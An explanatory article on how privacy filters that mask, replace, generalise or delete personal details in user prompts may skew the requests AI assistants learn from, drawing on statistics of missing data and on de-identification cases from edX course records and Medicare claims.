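# How privacy filtering of training prompts affects what AI assistants learn to handle

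## How personal information is removed from user prompts

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini learn part of their behaviour from prompts that people typed into earlier versions of the same products. Many of those prompts contain personally identifiable information (PII), which is text that identifies a person or that someone could link to one, such as a name, an address or an account number. Developers commonly pass the prompts through a privacy filter before training on them. This is any step that finds PII and removes either the PII itself or the text containing it.

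Someone who asks about an illness, a lawsuit or a quarrel with a sister may well mention who they are and who else is involved. A filter built to find names and numbers could therefore remove or distort some of the medical, legal and interpersonal requests in the training data, even though it wasn't designed to target those subjects. (An interpersonal request asks for help with a relationship, a conflict or a message involving another person.) Whether that happens, and whether assistants then answer such requests differently, depends first on what the filter does to a prompt.

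### Four treatments of one prompt

Take an invented prompt that mixes a health problem, a family dispute and a legal deadline:

> I'm Dana Whitlock, 43, of 18 Orchard Lane, Dayton, Ohio. I found out in March that I have multiple sclerosis. My brother Kevin thinks I can't look after our mother any more and has asked the court to make him her guardian instead of me. I have to respond by June 14 (case 24-PR-00871). Can you help me write to Kevin first? I don't want to lose him over this.

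**Masking** replaces each personal detail with a label and keeps the rest of the text:

> I'm [NAME], [AGE], of [ADDRESS]. I found out in [DATE] that I have multiple sclerosis. My brother [NAME] thinks I can't look after our mother any more and has asked the court to make him her guardian instead of me. I have to respond by [DATE] (case [NUMBER]). Can you help me write to [NAME] first? I don't want to lose him over this.

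Most of the request remains after filtering. A model can still learn that people with this disease get into this kind of dispute, and that the user wants a letter that preserves a relationship. But filtering has removed the state, and a good answer would depend on that state's guardianship law. It has also removed the urgency, and someone with three days left needs different help from someone with three months. Dana and Kevin now share a label, which does little harm here because "my brother" distinguishes them, but would do more in a story with five relatives.

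If the developer masks the answers as well, the model can learn to write placeholders where personal details belong. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, trained a language model on medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details, then repeated the training on masked copies. They looked at turns where a usable answer had to include such details, such as an email to the user's doctor. After training on the unmasked text, the model never left a placeholder in its reply. After training on the masked copies, it avoided placeholders on only 64.3% of the medical turns and 84.8% of the legal ones. The damage appeared mainly in these tasks that need personal details, while general measures, such as how closely the replies resembled reference answers, changed far less.

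**Surrogate replacement** swaps each real detail for an invented one of the same kind:

> I'm Carla Benning, 46, of 7 Mill Road, Tucson, Arizona. I found out in January that I have multiple sclerosis. My brother Martin thinks I can't look after our mother any more and has asked the court to make him her guardian instead of me. I have to respond by May 2 (case 23-GC-01140). Can you help me write to Martin first? I don't want to lose him over this.

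Replacing personal details with invented ones keeps a prompt realistic, so a model that trains on it gets practice at using names and dates. However, the details may no longer fit together. If the software changes Ohio to Arizona in the prompt but the answer still explains Ohio procedure, the model learns to match Arizona questions with Ohio procedure. The software also has to replace each name consistently. If it changes only some mentions of the user's brother from "Kevin" to "Martin", the user appears to have two brothers.

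**Generalisation** replaces a precise value with a broader one:

> I'm in my forties and live in the Midwest. I found out this year that I have a neurological condition. A close relative thinks I can't look after our mother any more and has asked the court to take over as her guardian. I have to respond within a few months. Can you help me write to them first? I don't want to lose them over this.

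Replacing an exact age with an age band removes almost no useful information. Replacing a diagnosis with "a neurological condition" removes much more, since advice about living with multiple sclerosis differs from advice about epilepsy or Parkinson's disease. Developers can generalise ages and places without losing the subject of the prompt, but they start to lose it when they also generalise diagnoses and family ties.

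**Deletion** drops the whole prompt, conversation or record because it contains personal information. The model learns nothing from Dana's prompt about multiple sclerosis, guardianship or brothers, and no placeholder shows that anything was removed.

### How prompts enter training, and why developers filter them

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large body of documents. In the next stage, post-training, the model learns from example conversations and ratings to act as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps in this stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on good responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The ratings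 often come from a reward model, a second model that developers fit to human comparisons of answers (*Large Language Models*, 2026). OpenAI has also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users.

The arithmetic of supervised fine-tuning matters for what a filter can do. As Furukawa and Oprea set it out, training minimises

L(θ) = −log f_θ(r | c, i)

where i is the user's instruction, c the earlier conversation, r the desired response and θ the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training makes r more probable given c and i. Only the words of the response count towards the loss. A name in the answer is thus something the model practises writing, whereas a name in the prompt is a circumstance under which it practises. Mask Dana's deadline and the model still learns to produce the answer, but it no longer learns to produce it because the deadline is near. In reinforcement learning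 the prompt is the whole exercise, so the stock of prompts determines which situations the model ever rehearses.

AI developers have trained models on real users' prompts for years. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used prompts that people had submitted through a web page for trying out the models. The researchers limited each organisation to roughly 200 prompts and filtered prompts containing personal information out of the training set, which suggests that they deleted those prompts rather than masking the details. By August 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing a tool that masks personal details in training data and a step that separates ChatGPT conversations from user accounts and filters out identifying information.

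One reason to filter prompts is that people read them. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked internal documents that humans were reading ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats could include sensitive personal information. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reported that the readers were outside contractors working on anonymised conversations, and OpenAI acknowledged that some sensitive information might remain visible. Google's Gemini app warns users that "Humans review some saved chats to improve Google AI," according to TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats*.

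The other reason is memorisation, which means that a model can reproduce parts of its training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave an openly available model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and let it generate text. Across a million runs, many of the outputs nearly duplicated examples from the model's post-training data. Comparing texts by meaning found at least ten times as many of these near-duplicates as searching for matching strings of characters. This extraction method requires control over the formatting, which companies do not normally give to users of closed models.

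Models can reveal personal details in the same way. When Furukawa and Oprea supplied only a person's name to a model trained on their medical conversations, the correct email address appeared among its fifty best guesses about twice as often as before that training. Later training on unrelated material may make the problem worse. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports more leakage after training that rewarded only correct answers to harmless factual questions.

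### From pattern rules to language models

The oldest detectors are pattern rules. A programmer specifies the format of an email address (characters, an @ sign, a domain) or a phone number, and the software flags whatever matches. This works for anything with a fixed format, but it fails on names like "Dana Whitlock" and cannot distinguish a case number from a part number.

Next came name recognisers, statistical models that learn from hand-labelled text which words belong to the name of a person, place or organisation. Under a convention from 1995, they mark each word as the beginning of a name, inside a name or outside any name. In "I'm Dana Whitlock", they mark "Dana" as the beginning and "Whitlock" as inside. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used free tool, combines pattern rules with a recogniser of this type. Furukawa and Oprea used Presidio for their masking. It missed nearly half of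 the place names. It also masked unrelated figures as dates of birth, including quantities of medication, which takes the dose out of a medical question without protecting anyone.

A recogniser can identify a name without being able to tell whether it is private. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone number, which means one thing in a public directory and another in a medical record. The newest detectors are language models that label each word based on the words around it, so the same string can receive different labels in different sentences. Some, such as the GLiNER family, let the user type in the kinds of detail to look for. Others use a fixed list, and OpenAI's detector is the best documented of these.

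### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI released Privacy Filter on 22 April 2026, a date that Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) records. Anyone may download and modify it, and it is small enough to run on a laptop, so text need not leave the machine before filtering. In its launch post OpenAI wrote that it uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work. The model recognises eight kinds of detail, which OpenAI (2026) defines in the accompanying model card:

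| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| private_person | Name of a private person, including identifying usernames |
| private_address | Location or address associated with a private person |
| private_email | Personal or identifying email address |
| private_phone | Phone number of a private person |
| private_url | Web or IP address that is private or identifies someone |
| private_date | Date of birth or other date that identifies a private person |
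| account_number | Card, bank or other account number |
| secret | Password, API key or other credential |

OpenAI built Privacy Filter from a text-generating model by replacing its output layer, so that it assigns labels instead of predicting the next word. OpenAI also let the model use the words on both sides of each position, whereas an ordinary text generator uses only the words before it. Privacy Filter labels the entire input in one pass. For every token (a word or piece of a word), it calculates probabilities for 33 classes: one for ordinary text, and four for each of the eight labels, according to whether the token begins a personal detail, continues it, ends it or makes up the whole of it. A final procedure scores complete sequences of labels and picks the best permissible one, which prevents errors such as marking the end of an address without marking its beginning.

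The model relies heavily on context to detect personal information. In one of OpenAI's tests on artificial sentences, it found 32% of phone numbers that stood alone and 92% of those that followed a clue such as "this is my home number". For private dates, the figures were 22% and 89%.

These percentages measure **recall**, the share of real personal details that a detector finds. Its counterpart is **precision**, the share of the detector's flags that are correct. Suppose a batch of prompts contains 100 personal details and a detector flags 120 stretches of text, 90 of them rightly. Recall is 90/100, or 90%, and precision is 90/120, or 75%. The F1 score combines the two:

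F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which here gives about 82%. F1 lies closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector cannot earn a high score by flagging everything. Low recall leaves people identifiable. Low precision strips out words that identified nobody, and for the question of what assistants learn it is the more worrying fault. Users of Privacy Filter can trade one against the other: a few settings make it readier to start a flag and to extend it, which raises recall at the price of broader removal, or do the reverse.

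OpenAI reported precision of 94.04% and recall of 98.04%, for an F1 of 96%, on its main benchmark, PII-Masking-300k, a large set of synthetic texts in several languages. The F1 rose to 97.43% after OpenAI corrected what it took to be labelling errors in the benchmark.

The released model did much worse on medical and legal text before fine-tuning. On SPY, a synthetic collection of medical consultations and legal questions, the model card reports a precision of 41%, a recall of 80% and an F1 of 54%. After OpenAI fine-tuned the model on a tenth of SPY's training examples, F1 rose to 96%. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, independently tested the model without fine-tuning and counted a flag as correct only if it began and ended at exactly the right character. By that stricter standard, precision was 32% on the medical part and 31% on the legal part, with recall above 80% on both. Presidio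 had a lower F1 than the model.

SPY counts two-thirds of what Privacy Filter flagged as errors, but not all of that text was harmless, because SPY treats only the details of the person asking as personal information. If Dana's prompt were in SPY, flagging "Kevin" would count as an error, though most people would call the name of a private man in a guardianship fight personal. Part of the rise from 54% to 96% therefore comes from the model learning SPY's rule about whose details count. That rule directly affects interpersonal requests, which nearly always involve somebody else. People disagree about such cases too. When Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 participants to redact documents, the participants matched the benchmark on 89.4% of the details it classed as always private, and on 47.7% of those whose privacy depended on context.

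Privacy Filter marks stretches of text but does not choose among the four treatments in Dana's example. The system around it masks, replaces or removes the marked text, or sends it to a person for review. OpenAI advises that human review, testing on text from the field in question and fine-tuning remain important in legal, medical and financial work. According to the model card, this is because missed details can expose people and excess redaction can remove context that a later reader needs. For example, a sample email in the launch post mentions a product launch on September 18, 2026, and the masked version replaces the date with a private-date label, although a product launch identifies no private person. A filter that treated Dana's court deadline the same way would produce the masked prompt shown earlier.

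### Personal information and sensitive topics

None of the eight labels covers a topic such as illness, divorce, debt or crime. The August edition of *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) left the list unchanged. In Dana's prompt, the words "multiple sclerosis", "guardian" and "I don't want to lose him" match none of the labels. OpenAI says the training policy prioritizes personal identifiers and often preserves context that is not strongly linked to a person.

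A sensitive topic is a subject people usually keep private, such as health or a relationship, whether or not anyone is identifiable. "What are the early signs of multiple sclerosis?" concerns a sensitive topic but contains no personal information, while "Send the parcel to Dana Whitlock, 18 Orchard Lane" contains a name and address but no sensitive topic. If all prompts resembled these two, filtering could remove every name and leave the medical questions untouched. Any harm comes from prompts that combine a sensitive topic with personal information, and its size depends on how common those prompts are and whether the developer masks the personal information or deletes the whole prompt.

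The way Furukawa and Oprea built their data hints at where the overlap lies. They began with medical and legal questions posted on Reddit. The posts often mentioned age, weight, medical history or drug use, but the researchers found no explicit personal information in them. People can ask for advice anonymously, so the researchers had to add this information by inventing follow-up tasks that call for it, such as editing an email to a doctor, asking about an insurance policy or drafting a court filing.

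## How a filter can change the mix of requests in theory

Suppose a developer sorts its conversations by topic and then deletes every conversation in which the filter finds personal information. Let p_t be topic t's share of the conversations before deletion, and r_t the proportion of topic t's conversations that the developer deletes. Out of N conversations, N × p_t concern topic t, and N × p_t(1 − r_t) of those survive. Dividing by the survivors on all topics gives the new share, and N cancels:

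p′_t = p_t(1 − r_t) / Σ_s p_s(1 − r_s)

If a filter deletes a fraction r_t of the conversations on topic t and a fraction r̄ of all conversations, it multiplies the topic's share by (1 − r_t)/(1 − r̄). The share shrinks if the topic's deletion rate is above the overall rate and grows if it is below. All shares stay the same only if every topic has the same deletion rate. A filter that removed 70% of every topic would therefore leave the mix unchanged, but a much milder one could still distort it if its deletion rates varied by topic.

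Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Topic | Before | Share before | Deletion rate | After | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 6,000 | 6% | 40% | 3,600 | 4.2% |
| Legal | 2,000 | 2% | 60% | 800 | 0.9% |
| Interpersonal | 4,000 | 4% | 50% | 2,000 | 2.3% |
| Other | 88,000 | 88% | 10% | 79,200 | 92.5% |
| All | 100,000 | 100% | 14.4% | 85,600 | 100% |

The number of legal conversations falls by 60%, and their share falls by 53%. If the developer collected 2.5 times as many conversations, the number of legal ones would return to 2,000, but their share would still be 0.9% because the new conversations would go through the same filter.

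Real deletion rates depend on how often people include personal information in each kind of request and on the filter's errors. A detector that labels doses as dates of birth, as Presidio did, raises the deletion rate for medical requests.

### Long prompts go first

Deletion rates can differ between topics even if their sentences are equally likely to contain personal information, because prompts on some topics may be longer. Suppose each sentence has a 2% chance of containing something the filter flags, independently of the others. A prompt of n sentences is then kept with probability 0.98ⁿ, so the developer deletes about 10% of 5-sentence prompts and about 55% of 40-sentence prompts.

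Differences in length alone could produce every deletion rate in the table. If each sentence had a 2% chance of getting the whole conversation deleted, the developer would lose about 10% of conversations that are 5 sentences long, 40% of those with 25 sentences, 50% of those with 34 and 60% of those with 45. Legal requests would be deleted more often than the rest if they were simply longer.

The same thing happens within a single topic. If half of the medical prompts have 5 sentences and half have 40, about two-thirds of those left after deletion are short. The filter keeps a question about the maximum dose of ibuprofen but probably deletes a page about three failed treatments, a sceptical doctor and a job at risk. A count of medical prompts wouldn't reveal this difference.

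The independence assumption exaggerates this somewhat. Someone who names a brother in one sentence will probably name him again in the next, so flags cluster in certain prompts and more of the other long prompts have none. With the same 2% average, the developer would delete fewer than 55% of the 40-sentence prompts, though normally still a larger share of them than of the short ones.

### Masking keeps the shares and changes the content

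A developer who masks private details keeps every conversation, so every r_t is zero and the shares don't change. Masking does remove information from the prompts, and whether that matters depends on what the model is supposed to learn from them.

Abowd and Schmutte (2015) make a version of this point about official statistics in *Economic Analysis and Statistical Disclosure Limitation*. The paper examines disclosure control, which is how statistical agencies alter data before release so that nobody can identify individuals. Abowd and Schmutte call an alteration ignorable if an analyst can disregard it and still get the right answer. For example, one US survey hides the exact value of incomes above a ceiling, which affects 4.6% of observations. This makes no difference to a researcher comparing the 90th percentile of income with the 10th, but it makes the data useless for studying the richest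 1%.

By that test, masking Dana's name is ignorable if the model is supposed to learn about multiple sclerosis, but masking the court deadline is not ignorable if the model is supposed to learn which of two letters a person in trouble should write first.

Abowd and Schmutte also describe swapping, in which an agency exchanges values between similar records. Swapping can keep a variable's overall distribution while disturbing its relation to other variables. Surrogate replacement has the same weakness, because the spread of states can look realistic even when prompts and answers no longer match.

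### Three kinds of missing data

Deleted conversations are missing data, and statisticians distinguish three ways data can go missing. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) explains them with examples from health records.

Data are missing completely at random when the missing cases are a random subset of all cases. For example, if a fault wiped a random tenth of a company's chat logs, the remaining conversations would still be a fair sample.

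Data are, confusingly, called "missing at random" when the missing cases differ from the others in ways that recorded variables explain. Doctors measure blood pressure less often in young, healthy people, so the missing readings would tend to be lower than the recorded ones. But among people of the same age and heart health, missing and recorded readings may be similar, and a researcher can then use those two variables to correct the figures. A privacy filter would fit this description if it removed more legal prompts than recipes and more long prompts than short ones, but the legal prompts it removed were representative of all legal prompts of the same length.

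Data are missing not at random when the chance of losing a value depends on the value itself, even among otherwise similar cases. Bhaskaran and Smeeth give the example of body weight, which a doctor is more likely to record after noticing that a patient is overweight. Privacy filtering probably also causes data to be missing not at random. For example, one of two equally long legal prompts might ask in general terms how a person contests a guardianship, while the other asks for a reply to a named petitioner in a numbered case. The developer keeps the general question and deletes the request for a reply, which calls for different skills.

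Abowd and Schmutte similarly judged that if an agency removes official records because they contain sensitive items, the loss is very unlikely to be random. They expected the most severe effects in studies of groups whose information is most likely to be sensitive. They also thought that properly applied disclosure control would not substantially affect many analyses, partly because agencies alter a limited number of values.

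The surviving data alone can't show which kind of loss has occurred. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* explains that a researcher can rule out "completely at random" by finding recorded variables that predict which cases are missing, but can't tell "at random" from "not at random" without outside knowledge. An outsider with a filtered chat log has this problem, but a developer doesn't, because it has the prompts before the filter runs and can compare what it deletes with what it keeps.

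### What more data and reweighting can repair

Collecting more conversations doesn't cure selection bias, the error that arises when the data kept differ systematically from the data removed. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) sets out an identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng for the error in a sample average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is how much the quantity varies from case to case, and ρ is the correlation between the quantity and being in the sample. In the invented example, f is 0.856 and ρ for legal requests is about −0.19. This gives an error of 1.1 percentage points, the gap between the true 2% and the 0.9% left after filtering. A simple random sample of about 170 conversations would typically be off by as much, so the 85,600 conversations in the filtered log are no more useful than that for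 estimating how often people ask about the law. A log a thousand times larger would have the same error, since neither f nor ρ would change. Meng warns that more data can therefore make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

Reweighting the remaining conversations can restore the original mix. *A causal inference framework for poststratification* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 400 men and 600 women from a population with 1,000 of each. Counting each man 1,000/400 = 2.5 times and each woman 1,000/600 ≈ 1.67 times restores the balance. After filtering, each remaining conversation of type t gets a weight of 1/(1 − r_t), where r_t is the fraction of that type deleted. In the example, the weights are 1.67 for medical conversations, 2.5 for legal, 2 for interpersonal and 1.11 for the rest, which restores the original shares of 6%, 2%, 4% and 88%.

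Oh and colleagues give three conditions for weighting to work. Within each group, inclusion in the sample must be independent of the thing being measured. Every group must have at least one member in the sample. Inclusion must not change the thing being measured. If all obese people refused to join a survey of obesity, the sample would show a rate of zero, and no weights could recover the true rate. Similarly, if the developer deletes every request to write to a named relative, doubling the weight of the remaining interpersonal prompts gives the model twice as much practice on general questions about siblings but none on writing to a named relative. Finer categories help only if some prompts in each category survive the filter.

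In training, a weight of 2.5 means either showing the model each example 2.5 times on average or multiplying that example's effect on the loss. Repeating examples helps only up to a point. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) mixed specialised text into general web text during a model's initial training and repeated the specialised part between one and seven times, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Models predicted unseen maths text best after about five repetitions. For medical text, the best results came after fewer repetitions, and with more the models began to overfit, meaning they fitted the particular examples at the expense of new ones. A weight of 2.5 is at least within the range tested, but a 95% deletion rate would require a weight of 20, far outside that range.

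Multiplying the loss has a different problem, which is that its effect can fade during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and gave one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but differently weighted models eventually behaved alike. Removing images of one animal changed the final predictions, and weighting the loss did not undo the change. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of these experiments and reached the same conclusion.

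This is less of a concern for assistants because the effect of weighting faded slowly. Byrd and Lipton also tested a language model that people typically fine-tune for three or four passes through the data, and with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 passes to settle. A developer who stops after a few passes would probably keep much of the benefit of weighting. The tested models were also classifiers, which differ greatly from assistants that write whole replies.

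### Why a smaller share may do no harm

None of this proves that an assistant gets worse at anything. Models learn most medical and legal facts during general training on documents, before they see any user prompts. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability comes from that stage, and post-training mainly teaches it how to present them to users.

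Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the hypothesis measurable by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. They then ask how short the program can be if it has access to a trained model. They studied maths, translation and following instructions, and for some of these tasks a 151-kilobyte program was enough to adapt a model to strong performance. If helping someone contest a guardianship works the same way, 800 legal conversations may be plenty to adapt a model to it.

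Two other points from Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that post-training still matters. Before post-training, models could reach their best scores on these tasks, but often only with programs megabytes or gigabytes long. Post-training reduced that length by several orders of magnitude. The ability may therefore be there from the start, but post-training makes it easy to reach, and people asking ordinary questions depend on that. They also discuss critics who found that scores on many tasks keep rising through a large amount of post-training.

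How fast scores level off seems to depend on the skill. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on varying amounts of maths, code and general chat. General conversational ability appeared with around a thousand examples and improved slowly after that, whereas maths kept improving as the data grew. The number of examples mattered more than their share of the mix. If that holds for medical and legal requests, the "After" column in the table above matters more than the "Share after" column, and a developer can fix the problem by collecting more conversations. But a general chat benchmark could easily miss a decline in a skill as specific as writing letters to estranged relatives.

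Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, provide numbers for a rough estimate. They fine-tuned small models on one kind of text at a time and fitted the error in predicting unseen text of that kind to

L = A / (N^α × D^β) + E

where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of distinct fine-tuning text, and A, α, β and E are constants for each kind of text. E is the part of the error that neither a larger model nor more text removes. Deleting a proportion r of the text multiplies the rest of the error by (1 − r)^(−β). The fitted β was 0.01 for abstracts of medical papers, 0.05 for legal documents, 0.05 for a company's emails and 0.19 for maths exercises. With the deletion rates from the invented example, the reducible error would rise by about 0.5% for medical text, 5% for legal text and 3.5% for emails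 (standing in for interpersonal requests). Losing 60% of the maths exercises would raise it by 19%.

Those penalties are small, but Bethune and colleagues reduced the text at random rather than removing the most personal documents first. They also used abstracts and legal documents, not conversations. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open post-training recipe, includes a test with real chats. When its developers left out the data drawn mainly from WildChat, a collection of user conversations, performance fell slightly but noticeably on most skills.

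Training on one topic can also improve performance on another. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models by reinforcement learning on 3,000 problems from each of six domains, separately and together. Maths, code and science improved even when the training problems came from other domains, while logic, simulation and questions about tables needed training problems of their own. Cheng and colleagues attribute this difference to how much material from each domain the models' general training had already included. Similarly, in *When Domains Interact* (2026), accuracy on a logic test reached about 97% after training on logic but mostly levelled off near 30% after training on other subjects.

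Public documents contain a lot of medicine and law, so on this pattern those topics should benefit from training on other things. Private messages between relatives are scarcer in public text, so interpersonal requests would be the most vulnerable of the three to filtering. This analogy is weak because the pattern comes from domains where reinforcement learning relied on answers that software could check, and software can't check whether a letter kept the peace between Dana and Kevin.

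Finally, a large dataset may still contain enough legal conversations after filtering. With 100 million conversations in the same invented mix, 800,000 legal ones would remain, and a model probably doesn't need more than that.

A large number of examples may not be enough if they make up a small share of the training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. The models memorised almost none of the biographies when their share of the mix was below a critical level. Even at 20% of the mix, a 70-million-parameter model scored near zero after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a small model has limited capacity and lowers its overall error more by using it on the web text, so it doesn't store the rarer material until that material's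 share passes a threshold. The threshold falls as models grow, though, and commercial assistants are far larger than the models in these experiments. Memorising arbitrary birthplaces is also a different task from learning to answer a frightened person well, when the model already has most of the relevant knowledge.

To find out which of these considerations matters most for a particular filter, a developer would have to count conversations by topic and length before and after deletion, which gives the real values of r_t. It would also have to compare deleted and surviving prompts of the same topic and length, because weighting can't correct for differences between them. If it masks details instead of deleting conversations, it would need to measure how often a good answer depends on a masked detail.

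Researchers would then have to train the same model separately on three sets of conversations: the unfiltered set, the filtered set, and a set with conversations deleted at random until each topic has as many left as in the filtered set. The gap in answer quality between the unfiltered and randomly thinned versions would measure the effect of having fewer examples. Any further gap between the randomly thinned and filtered versions would measure the effect of losing the most personal ones.

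## What happened when research records were de-identified

For some research records, researchers could measure how much privacy protection changed their results, because they either held the originals or could work out what was missing. The records come from online courses and health care, not chatbots. But the most detailed results come from cases where whole records were deleted, and deleting a whole prompt is also the harshest thing a privacy filter can do.

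### Online courses lost their most active students

In May 2014 a team from Harvard and MIT published records from 16 free courses on edX, the online teaching platform the two universities launched. *Privacy, Anonymity, and Big Data in the Social Sciences* (Daries, Reich and colleagues, 2014) compared de-identified versions of these records with the original dataset. The original had 841,687 rows, each covering one person's registration for one course, with details such as country, age, grade and number of days active.

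The team wanted to comply with US law on student records, which bars publishing data that would let anyone identify a student with reasonable certainty. Removing usernames and internet addresses was simple. It was harder to deal with details that are harmless alone but can identify someone in combination. The team therefore applied k-anonymity, which requires each record to match at least k − 1 others on the details that could identify someone. They set k at 5, so each record had to match at least four others on six details: country, gender, age, level of education, course and number of forum posts. They included the number of posts because anyone could count a user's posts on the public forums and look for the same number in the data.

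If the data include only one student from Latvia, her record fails the test. The team could list her as European, remove her location or delete her record. They tried two combinations of these methods. For the published version, which relied more on deletion, they merged countries with few students into regions, removed the time of day from dates and then deleted every row that still had too few matches. The alternative relied more on generalisation. They grouped birth years into pairs and post counts above ten into groups of five, which left fewer rows to delete.

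The published version lost 24% of the rows and the alternative lost 18%. Neither loss fell evenly on different kinds of student:

| What the student did | Share before | Share after (more generalisation) | Rows deleted | Share after (more deletion) | Rows deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered only | 34.8% | 37.3% | 12% | 37.6% | 18% |
| Viewed less than half the chapters | 55.8% | 56.2% | 17% | 56.1% | 24% |
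| Explored half or more | 4.3% | 3.6% | 31% | 3.5% | 38% |
| Earned a certificate | 5.1% | 2.9% | 54% | 2.8% | 58% |

The shares are from Daries and colleagues, and the deletion rates were calculated from them by rearranging the share formula in the previous section. Both methods deleted the records of more than half of the students who earned a certificate, but less than a fifth of those who signed up and never opened the course. Anyone who used the published data to study how many people finish online courses, a contentious question at the time, would have found a completion rate only slightly more than half the true one.

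Nobody set out to remove successful students. Only 8% of students posted in the forums at all, and those who did tended to be active in other ways too. Hundreds of thousands of people share a post count of zero, whereas very few share a count of 37, so the keenest students were the likeliest to have a rare combination of details. Among students who explored a course or earned a certificate, the median number of recorded actions fell from 3,645 to 2,194 in one version and 2,052 in the other. (The article describes this as a fall to two-thirds, but the figures work out at 60% and 56%.)

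Course size also mattered, because a small group contains fewer potential matches. A course with 12,243 registrations lost 54% of them in the published version, while the largest course, with 181,410, lost only 6%. The largest course also had the advantage of being matched on five details instead of six, because it ran outside the edX platform and the team had no forum data for it.

De-identification changed much of the dataset only slightly. The share of students with at least a bachelor's degree was 63% before and after, so a researcher who checked the release against the known education levels of edX students would have found nothing wrong. The share of women fell from 29% to 26%. Daries and colleagues report that no correlation between the measures of activity and achievement changed direction. They could test only the analyses they already had, and they warned that others might suffer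 more.

A developer checking a filtered chat log could be misled in the same way, because the proportions of users by country or device might hardly change even if the filter removed the most detailed conversations.

### Broader categories saved the averages but blurred the relationships

*How to De-Identify Your Data*, a follow-up on the same records, attributed the distortion to deleting rows with rare combinations of details, which biases an average when those combinations go with unusually high or low values. Three tests supported this explanation. Raising k, which deletes more rows, pushed the average grade further from its true value. Leaving out the identifying details whose rarity was most closely linked to grades or activity reduced the error, and artificially strengthening the link increased it.

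In a hypothetical course of 100 students, 90 never post in the forum and have an average grade of 2%. The other 10 each have a different post count and average 60%, so the average for the whole course is 7.8%. If the students are otherwise alike and k is 5, all 10 posters must be removed, and the average drops to 2%. Reporting their post counts as "1 to 50" gives all 10 the same value, so they can stay and the average remains 7.8%. But researchers can no longer tell whether students who post 40 times do better than students who post twice.

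The real data showed the same trade-off. As the groups of post counts widened in the follow-up, the average grade approached its true value of 0.045 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but the correlations between posting and other measures became less accurate. Daries and colleagues had found a similar pattern. Across all registrants, the correlation between forum posts and days active was 0.207 in both the original and published versions, but 0.104 in the version that generalised post counts.

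Groups that were narrow where students were plentiful and wide where they were scarce distorted the correlations less than groups of constant width. The follow-up also required every group to contain a minimum number of records. With a minimum of 5,000, the proportions of students at each level of activity were within three percentage points of the original, and most were within one. The follow-up found no setting that was best for everything. A minimum of 10,000 brought the proportions closer to the original but distorted the correlations more, while a minimum of 3,000 kept the correlations close to the original but left some of the proportions well off.

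Broadening post counts also saved far more records than broadening birth years did. This suggests that a developer that deletes conversations could easily count which kind of detail triggers the most deletions in each topic, then mask or generalise that kind first. If dates cause most of the losses among legal prompts, replacing "June 14" with "in three days" would save those prompts and keep the information about urgency that an answer needs.

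### Deleting addiction claims removed other diagnoses too

US regulations from the 1970s, known as Part 2, specially protect the records of people in treatment for alcohol or drug use. Many people had avoided treatment because they feared prosecution or the loss of a job, a home or custody of their children, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Protections for Individuals with Substance Use Disorders* (2017). In late 2013 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs two large public health insurance programmes, began applying these rules to the claims data it supplied to researchers. A claim is a bill for care that lists the patient's diagnoses and procedures. CMS withheld every claim with a code for a substance use disorder.

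In *CMS's statement about data withholding*, Frakt published the agency's explanation. CMS said its research files had historically contained no names or other identifying details, so it had seen no need to withhold anything. Then researchers began asking for identifiable data that they could link to other sources, and the growth of outside databases made it easier to re-identify patients. In 2013, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, which was responsible for Part 2, advised CMS not to release addiction treatment data without patients' consent. Frakt objected that the regulations expressly allowed disclosure for research. The Congressional Research Service describes a narrower exception, under which only treatment programme directors could authorise such disclosures and insurers could not pass on what they had received.

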